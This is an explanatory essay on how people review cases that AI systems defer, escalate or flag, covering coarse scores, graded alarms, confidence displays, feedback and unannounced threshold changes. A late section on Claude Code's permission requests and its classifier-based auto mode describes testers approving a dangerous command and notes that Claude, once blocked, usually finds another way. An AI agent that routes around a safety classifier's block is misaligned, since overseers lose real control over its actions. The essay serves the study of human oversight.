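Hiding the exact score can bring people closer to that policy, as an example shows. Suppose two applicants score 0.55 and 0.95, and a specialist dislikes something in both files. She treats it as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of one-half, although the AI's score already reflects it. If she sees the exact scores, she lowers her estimate of the first applicant's chance of repaying to 38% and wrongly denies the loan, but she lowers the second only to 90% and approves it. If she knows only that both scores are above 0.5 and that such scores average 0.75, she estimates 60% for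 each applicant and approves both.

The cut has to be at the score where the decision should change. A cut at 70 puts an applicant who scores 60 in the same group as people who will almost certainly default. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, under certain conditions, the best single cut is close to the score at which someone who knew only the AI's score would switch decisions. In their experiment that was 50, because wrong approvals and wrong denials were equally bad. In a screening programme where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, it would be about 17.

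An escalation is also a score with two levels, since the reviewer learns that the case scored above a threshold. But an organisation may choose that threshold to suit the number of cases its staff can review. If the threshold is far from the point where the decision should change, knowing that the AI flagged the case could help the reviewer as little as the cuts at 30 and 70 did.

### Why the result may not carry over to deferred cases

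The loan specialists saw applications with scores across the whole range, but a system that defers when it is uncertain decides the extreme cases itself. Suppose the two applicants above had scored 0.55 and 0.69. With exact scores, the specialist would put their chances at 38% and 53%, and would approve the second. If she knew only that deferred applicants above 0.50 average 0.62, she would put both at 45% and deny them. The two-level score worked in the first example because the strong case made up for the weak one, but a system that defers only uncertain cases wouldn't send her the strong ones.

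The reviewer of a deferred case may also know something the AI doesn't. If the flaw the specialist noticed were new information and deserved the weight she gave it, the applicant who scored 0.55 really would have a 38% chance of repaying. She would be right to deny the loan, but the two-level score would lead her to approve it.

This may be why the fact-checking experiment had a different result. Three average scores did no better than exact ones in that experiment, where people could search the web and the AI could not. The participants were laypeople, which could also explain the result. In July 2025 Dreyfuss and Hoong were running further experiments in which people had information that the AI lacked, such as an interview.

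If reviewers have nothing to add, a designer should ask why they are deciding at all. In the loan experiment, the AI alone would have beaten the best design by eight points. Dreyfuss and Hoong were considering decisions that an organisation can't fully automate, for instance because lenders fear lawsuits over discrimination. Their result fits cases referred because a person must sign off, but it fits much less well when the system defers because it expects the person to do better.

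Simplifying information has limited benefits, even for people who update their beliefs badly. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows that biased updating is hardest to correct for in the decisions where information would be most valuable to a rational person. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which people face an extra penalty for errors made against the AI's recommendation. In that model, it can be better to give recommendations only for clear cases and to show uncertain cases without one.

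The best cut may also vary from person to person. Compared with no AI, the cut at 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points but women's by only 2.6. Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model of each specialist's decisions to predict who would do better with a different cut. Based on the model, they assigned 45% of the specialists a cut of 30 or 70 instead, with a predicted further gain of 2.5 points on average. In July 2025 they were still testing these personal cuts in a second experiment.

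A coarse message can also affect which cases people examine. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a decision-maker who sees an algorithm's advice and can spend effort to review a case more closely. An algorithm provider who shares liability for errors will design the advice to prompt or prevent that review. The same message may then cover cases that call for opposite decisions, and the decision-maker may review the wrong ones. Yang shows that the combined system can do worse than the better of the person and the algorithm working alone, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Making the decision-maker bear more of the liability reduces the problem.

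### Graded alarms

The idea of showing a few levels of risk is much older than these experiments. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, trace it to a 1988 proposal by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz. Designers of industrial alarms usually set a low threshold to miss as little as possible. Operators then get many false alarms and start to ignore the real ones. A graded alarm keeps the low threshold but separates strong alerts from weak ones.

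Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. While working on another task, the students decided whether to repair containers that an alarm system had flagged. The system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, in one, two or three colours depending on the group. The students couldn't inspect the containers, but they knew how often each kind of alert was right.

| Colours | Alert | Number | Real faults | Average number repaired |
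|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Two | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Three | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the most errors with one colour and the fewest with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not change significantly.

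The penalty was the same for a needless repair and a missed fault, so the best strategy was to act only on alerts that were right more than half the time. When all alerts were one colour, an ideal operator would have ignored them and made about 29 errors, while the students made about 35, judging by their response rates. With two colours, an ideal operator would have acted only on red alerts and made about 17 errors, compared with about 22 for the students.

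A third colour, yellow, could not have helped an ideal operator, because yellow alerts were right exactly half the time. But it reduced the students' errors to about 18, because they almost stopped responding to yellow. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students treated yellow like green, which meant all was well, and so reduced the system to two levels. If so, a single alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

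A reviewer of escalated cases can open the file, so she has less reason to ignore a weak alert. Grading alerts would still help her set her prior. In the Transpara mammography data, cancer rates differed thirteenfold between "elevated" and "intermediate" scans, and a reviewer who knows only that the AI didn't rate a scan as low-risk can't tell which of the two she has.

### How sure, but not of what

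A designer might show the reviewer the AI's confidence without its prediction, such as "the AI is 60% sure." For a yes-or-no question, the score could then be 0.4 or 0.6, so the reviewer learns how hard the case was for the AI but little about whether the case is positive. If positives are rare, she can guess that 0.4 is more likely, because the AI will give far more scores of 0.4 than of 0.6. Telling her only that the AI deferred the case gives her the same kind of information, but less precisely.

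The nearest evidence comes from two experiments in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023). In them, 135 people sorted noisy images into 16 categories, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice. In one experiment, the advice was a single highlighted category. In the other, categories were shaded green, with darker shades where the AI was more confident. Each person worked with one of three AIs, which were worse than people at the task, about as good, or better.

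Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best AI and lowered them by 23% with the worst. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the best AI and about 64% with the worst. Displaying confidence had no significant effect with the AI that was about as good as people. It also made people more likely to change their first answer with the worst AI and less likely with the best.

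Only 20 to 24 people worked with each combination of AI and display. The paper's regressions adjust for image noise, but the paper doesn't mention adjusting for differences between people, so the effects may be less certain than they look.

The worst AI was also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues can't separate the two problems, so their result isn't clear evidence against displaying confidence on deferred cases, where the AI is at its weakest. If an AI is right 55% of the time, reporting 55% confidence gives people good reason to rely on themselves, but reporting 90% misleads them. In the fact-checking experiment, showing calibrated scores on deferred statements did no measurable harm. Before displaying confidence, a designer should check that it is calibrated among the deferred cases.

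### Sending reasons with the case

An AI can also tell the expert what made it unsure. *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023) argues that learning to defer gives people either too much help or too little. When the machine decides, the expert may anchor on its answer, and when it defers, she gets no help. The paper proposes that the machine offer guidance in words and leave the decision entirely to the expert.

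Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that also defers and gives guidance, but its guidance includes a suggested answer. A language model checks reports of spinal MRI scans for three kinds of narrowing at each of six places in the lower spine. When it is unsure, it sends the question to a person with its best reason for a diagnosis, its best reason against, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, the report described a narrowed opening that was pressing on a nerve but didn't name the condition, and the model gave a 60% probability that the condition was present.

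The reviewer learns much more from this than from a deferral status. She knows the difficulty is in the report's wording and can go straight to the relevant sentence. She would need to respond differently if the difficulty came from a blurred scan or an unusual patient.

The researchers tested the guidance on the 30 questions about which the model was least certain, roughly 5% of the test set. The 20 participants had biomedical backgrounds but did not specialise in spinal disorders. They answered each question first and moved on if their answer matched the model's. Otherwise, the guidance appeared and they could keep or change their answer.

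All 20 were more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to change their answers when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to the model.

Of the experiments on partial and late display described here, only this pilot used cases an AI had deferred, and its design leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. Guidance appeared only when the model disagreed with the participant, so its appearance revealed the disagreement and, for a yes-or-no question, the model's answer. Participants also got a second look at only those questions. A group that saw only "the AI disagrees, do you want to reconsider?" would have shown how much the reasons added. The guidance also couldn't correct errors that the participant and the model shared.

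Strong and colleagues write that clinicians would need teaching about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The pilot limited this risk by making people answer first. If a hospital sent the suggestion along with the case, the reviewer would read "60%" before forming a view, and we can't tell from the pilot how well she would then resist a wrong suggestion. A designer could leave out the conclusion and the probability, which would be closer to what Banerjee and colleagues propose. Even then, a strong reason for a diagnosis next to a weak one against it would reveal which answer the model favored.

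### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of making a judgment before seeing the AI's output, with 19 veterinary radiologists. They looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's confidence in each finding along with the image, and a red triangle marked any finding at 60% or above. The other eight recorded their own judgments first, then saw the same information and could revise them.

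Vets who saw the AI's output from the start accepted 71% of the findings it flagged, while those who made their own judgment first accepted 65%. Nearly all of the difference came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. On critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%. Both groups averaged roughly 190 seconds per image.

The triangle seems to have mattered more than the number beside it. Among vets who saw everything at once, acceptance rose from 20% for findings with a confidence of 55–59% to 48% for those at 60–65%. Among vets who judged first, it rose less, from 25% to 40%. So when a design shows an exact score next to a flag like this, people may respond mainly to the flag.

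Having radiologists judge a case before seeing the AI's score helped when the AI was wrong and did harm when the AI was right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vets who saw the AI at once | 96% correct | 62% correct |
| Vets who judged first | 94% correct | 66% correct |

If these differences held for deferred cases, asking experts to judge first would be better whenever the AI would have been right on fewer than two-thirds of them. In the camera-trap queue, the AI was right on 57.7%, so asking for a first judgment would have raised accuracy by about half a percentage point. This is only a rough guide because the margins of error are as large as the differences. Fogliato and colleagues also chose X-rays that radiologists had often disagreed about, whereas a deferral rule would choose ones the AI was unsure about.

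Results from other experiments are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues review three earlier ones with laypeople. In one, people made slightly better predictions when they answered first, in another it made no difference, and in the third, people who answered first followed wrong advice less often. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether specialists saw the loan application or the AI's message first, and whether they had to state a probability in between. Neither made a systematic difference, but specialists saw the AI's message first in only about a tenth of the decisions.

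A first judgment should limit double counting, because the reviewer reads the file before the score can influence her reading. But the vets who judged first may have avoided double counting mostly by ignoring the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, and those 70 were about 5% of the judgments that conflicted with the AI's flags. They also rated the AI as useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the other group.

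People sometimes accept late advice, as radiologists in the German screening study did with 1,077 of the safety net's alerts. Those alerts were rare and required an answer, whereas the vets had to search 33 confidence figures per image for disagreements. Holding back the AI's output may work better if the system then points out only the disagreements that matter most.

### What the referral has already revealed

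Showing the score late can keep it from influencing the first judgment, but the referral can still influence that judgment if the reviewer knows that an AI sent the case. In the 10,000-case example, a reviewer who knew that her case came from the high band started at 55% and reached 92% after finding evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10.

Now the system shows her a score of 0.55. She should stay at 92%, because she had already assumed a 55% chance of a positive when the case was referred to her. If she treats the score as fresh evidence that raises the chance from the overall rate of 1% to 55%, she will multiply her odds by another 121 and end up above 99.9%. That would count the AI's assessment twice, once through the referral and again through the score. She should instead replace the prior of 55% with the score and then apply her own evidence. With a score of 0.75, she would reach 97%.

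The designer can prevent this by using control cases to hide the referral until the reviewer has made her first judgment. She would then judge the file from a known starting point, such as the overall rate, and learn the score and the reason for the referral together. Alternatively, the designer could have her report only how strongly the file points to a positive case and leave the multiplication to the system.

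## How reviewers learn what a referral means, and what happens when the rule changes

To start from the right prior, a reviewer has to know what share of her queue is positive. The fact-checkers saw that share on their screens, but most reviewers aren't told it and have to learn it from how their cases turn out. Many also have little experience with AI, as did most of the clinicians in the hospital study.

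### What outcomes can teach

To learn the share, a reviewer needs to see outcomes for both the cases she approved and the ones she refused. Those outcomes also have to come from something other than her own decision.

The employee who declines 84 of 100 fraudulent requests and 16 of 100 honest ones will decline about 53 of 100 requests in the high band, where 55 are fraudulent, and approve the other 47. If she later hears only about the requests she approved, she will see a fraud rate of 19%, far below the actual 55%. If investigators follow up only the ones she declined, she will see a rate of 87%, far above it.

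Lenders learn whether an applicant will repay only if they approve the loan. Breast radiologists mostly learn whether a patient has cancer when they recall the patient, because biopsies follow recalls. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the lender's problem, which also affects judges who decide on bail, because they find out whether a defendant reoffends only if they release the defendant. In one example from the paper, everyone the model accepts has the same outcome. Retraining on those people alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, because no outcome contradicts it.

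One-sided feedback can also leave people too suspicious. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who learned the outcome every time were less cynical than those who learned it only after trusting someone. The second group probably began with a low opinion of the strangers they turned down and never saw evidence against it. If they had just averaged the outcomes they saw, one-sided feedback should have made them too trusting, since they saw outcomes only for strangers who looked reliable.

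An employee may not learn the true share of fraudulent requests if her own decisions are recorded as outcomes. In a random sample with 1% fraud, she would decline about 17 requests in 100, nearly all of them honest. If her office records every refusal as a fraud, she will conclude that about 17% of requests are fraudulent.

People can sometimes improve without feedback. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making* (2018), Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen asked three people to judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. In each block of 15 to 42 trials, one direction was more common. Nobody told the participants which direction it was or whether their answers were right, but they gradually leaned towards the common direction and became more accurate.

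They did this by giving more weight to clear trials than to doubtful ones. They also seem to have judged each trial's clarity as if both directions were equally likely, so their growing expectation didn't count as evidence for itself. An employee could likewise count a refusal as a likely fraud only to the extent that the file alone supports it.

But these participants knew which base rates were possible and learned the true one at the end of each block. The people who judged blood cells without feedback had not been told the prevalence and did not adjust when it changed.

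### Alarms that are often false

Much of the laboratory evidence on learning from outcomes comes from studies of alarms. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) interrupted participants' work on a tracking task with warnings, only some of which were true. Participants earned bonuses for tracking accurately and for responding quickly to warnings. Most responses were quick when at least 39% of the warnings were true, but slow when only 25% were. Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to the best possible given the rewards.

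In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) got a less flattering result when they gave 138 students a demanding task along with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were true. The other 10% answered all the alarms or none.

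Matching shows that people have learned the rate, but it is a poor way to use that knowledge. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, both kinds of error are equally bad, and there is no way to check an alarm. Someone who answers every alarm will be right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random three-quarters of them will be right 62.5% of the time.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) separated learning how often alarms are true from using that knowledge. Fifty-six students ran a simulated chemical plant in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. They first made 100 practice decisions, with a buzzer after every wrong one. Their estimates of the alarm's reliability were then usually close to the truth, so immediate feedback on each of 100 decisions was enough to learn the rate.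 The researchers also showed the students the true figures before the main test.

In the groups where 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students answered nearly every alarm by the end. In the groups where half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. The averages for these groups looked as if students were matching their response rate to the share of true alarms, but they came mostly from combining students who ignored nearly all the alarms with students who didn't.

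Those who answered only some alarms tended to answer more than matching would predict. When 10% of alarms were true, they answered 20%. Manzey and colleagues think these people were reluctant to ignore an alarm. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* likewise found that people only partly adjusted to how valid a warning was. Participants had the most trouble ignoring worthless warnings when the warnings were integrated with the information being judged. A box drawn on a scan might therefore be harder to discount than a flag in a worklist.

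People ignored far fewer alarms when Manzey and colleagues let them check the alarms against other data, much as a reviewer can open the file, although the effect depended on their workload. A reviewer who has learned that most of her referrals are harmless may therefore still open each file but read it less carefully when she is busy.

### Learning what a confidence score means

Li and Steyvers, whose participants learned to correct for an overconfident AI, also tested three other kinds of confidence score. Participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as most common and its confidence score. The colours were equally common, so participants could judge the AI only by learning what its confidence scores meant. The AI was right half the time in every group.

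| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for a score that was too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard one. Many failed to learn to use the reversed score. In that group, 44% never got above 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Everyone started out expecting higher confidence to mean a better answer. According to a model fitted to their choices, those who failed ended up roughly ignoring the score, while the rest learned to read it backwards.

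If this carries over to referrals, a reviewer who overestimates how risky her queue is should correct her estimate quickly once she sees outcomes. A clinician who takes a deferral as reassurance, when deferred conditions are more likely to be present, has the direction wrong, and feedback might teach her only to ignore the message.

The immediate feedback also made learning unusually easy, and Li and Steyvers expect people to learn less well when feedback is late or missing.

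### An unannounced change

In the 10,000-case example, suppose a reviewer has been receiving cases from the middle and high bands and has learned that 9.1% of them are positive. The designer then raises the threshold without telling her, so that she receives only the high band. Her prior should now be 55%, but she still uses 9.1%. When she finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, she concludes that the case is 50% likely to be positive instead of 92%.

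If both errors are equally bad, she should now call a case positive unless the evidence points at least slightly towards innocence. If she keeps her old prior, she waits for a likelihood ratio above 10 and misses more positives. If the rule changes the other way, her queue goes from the high band alone to both bands. She then puts the probability of a positive at 92% when it should be 50%, and makes more false positives.

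The table shows how large these errors are for a reviewer with the same discrimination as the benefits employee, assuming her evidence is independent of the AI's.

| Queue after the change | Prior she uses | Missed positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| High band only (55 positives, 45 negatives) | 55% (right) | 7 | 8 |
| High band only | 9.1% (old) | 31 | 1 |
| Both bands (91 positives, 909 negatives) | 9.1% (right) | 51 | 14 |
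| Both bands | 55% (old) | 12 | 167 |

If the reviewer hears only about the cases she calls positive, she may not notice that the queue has narrowed. The share of those cases that are really positive rises from 74% to 97%, so she seems to be doing better even though she misses more than half of the positives. A widened queue would be easier to notice, because the share would fall from 85% to 32%.

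If she learned every outcome promptly, she could detect the narrowing within about ten cases. Four or more positives in ten would occur about 1% of the time under the old rule and about 90% of the time under the new one. But she has to be looking for a change. Suppose she has seen 100 outcomes from the old queue, nine of them positive, and then sees 20 from the new one, 11 of them positive. If she pools them, she will estimate 17%. If she had known when the rule changed, she would have dropped the first 100 and estimated 55%.

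Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A reviewer would need more than a hundred outcomes to tell a queue with 4% positives from one with 9.1%.

People may adjust even more slowly than this arithmetic suggests. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, had 240 people use the same AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Within each task, people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For every ten points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three or four points higher at the start of the next. The study measured beliefs about accuracy, not prevalence, but reviewers could bring old expectations to a new model in the same way.

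The share of positives in a queue can also change even if the rule stays the same. The alarm in the chemical-plant experiment always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones, but the researchers raised the share of true alarms from 10% to 90% just by making faults more common. Reviewers can cause such a shift themselves. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* points out that skilled operators make dangerous events rarer, so a larger share of their warnings are false. Similarly, a fraud team that deters fraud would find a larger share of honest people in its queue.

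### Permission requests from coding agents

Some of the largest queues of mostly harmless referrals come from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. Anthropic's Claude Code has by default asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

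A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented, but they may have rejected some because they wanted something else built, so this is weak evidence of how carefully they check for danger.

A controlled study by Anthropic is more informative. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

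A low prior can't easily explain this by itself. Someone who expects one command in 1,000 to be harmful should still refuse one that would obviously destroy data, because the evidence is overwhelming once she reads it. The testers probably weren't reading closely. This resembles how people stop searching early when targets are rare, and it suggests that a learned prior can affect whether people look at a case as well as how they weigh what they find.

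The decline over a session fits this explanation, but it also fits tiredness or a wish to finish. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether their criterion or their discrimination changed. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and some may have read the command and not cared. Anthropic was also using the study to support a product decision. To isolate the learned prior, researchers could keep the number of requests fixed and vary how many of the earlier ones were harmful.

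The product decision changed the routing rule. "Auto mode" has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026. In this mode, a classifier checks commands and blocks any it labels dangerous. Claude then usually finds another way or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for permission.

A request for approval that once meant only that there was a command to run may now mean that the classifier has been blocking commands. A user who still approves requests out of habit is in the same position as the reviewer whose queue was narrowed without her knowledge. In an earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless commands and 83% of a small set of real overreaching ones. At those rates, if one command in 1,000 were harmful, about one in six blocked commands would be harmful. Neither article reports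 how users respond to requests that follow a series of blocks.

### What reviewers need to be told

When a threshold changes, the designer can tell reviewers the new prior before the first case arrives, because it is the average score of the cases the new rule would refer. A notice might read, "From Monday you will receive only the highest-risk cases. About 55 in 100 will be positive, up from 9 in 100." If the notice gave only the new threshold, reviewers would have to guess the share of positive cases. The date lets them know which past outcomes to disregard.

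Anyone who handles the cases the system doesn't refer also needs to know the share of positives among them, which rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 220 after the referral rule narrows.

When a new model is introduced, the designer has to use past cases with known outcomes to check that its scores are calibrated, and reviewers need to know what information it uses. If the new model takes into account a shadow on the scans that the old one ignored, the share of positives in the queue might stay the same, but a reviewer who gave the shadow the same weight as before would count it twice, because the referral already reflects it.

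A notice may not be enough, because some of the students in the chemical plant knew the exact rates and still answered alarms that were nearly always false. The organisation could also have someone else check a random sample of both approved and refused cases, without seeing the first decision, and send the results back to the reviewer. Fifty such checks would estimate the share of positives to within about 14 percentage points, which is easily enough to tell 55% from 9%. Continuing the checks can also reveal unplanned changes in the queue.
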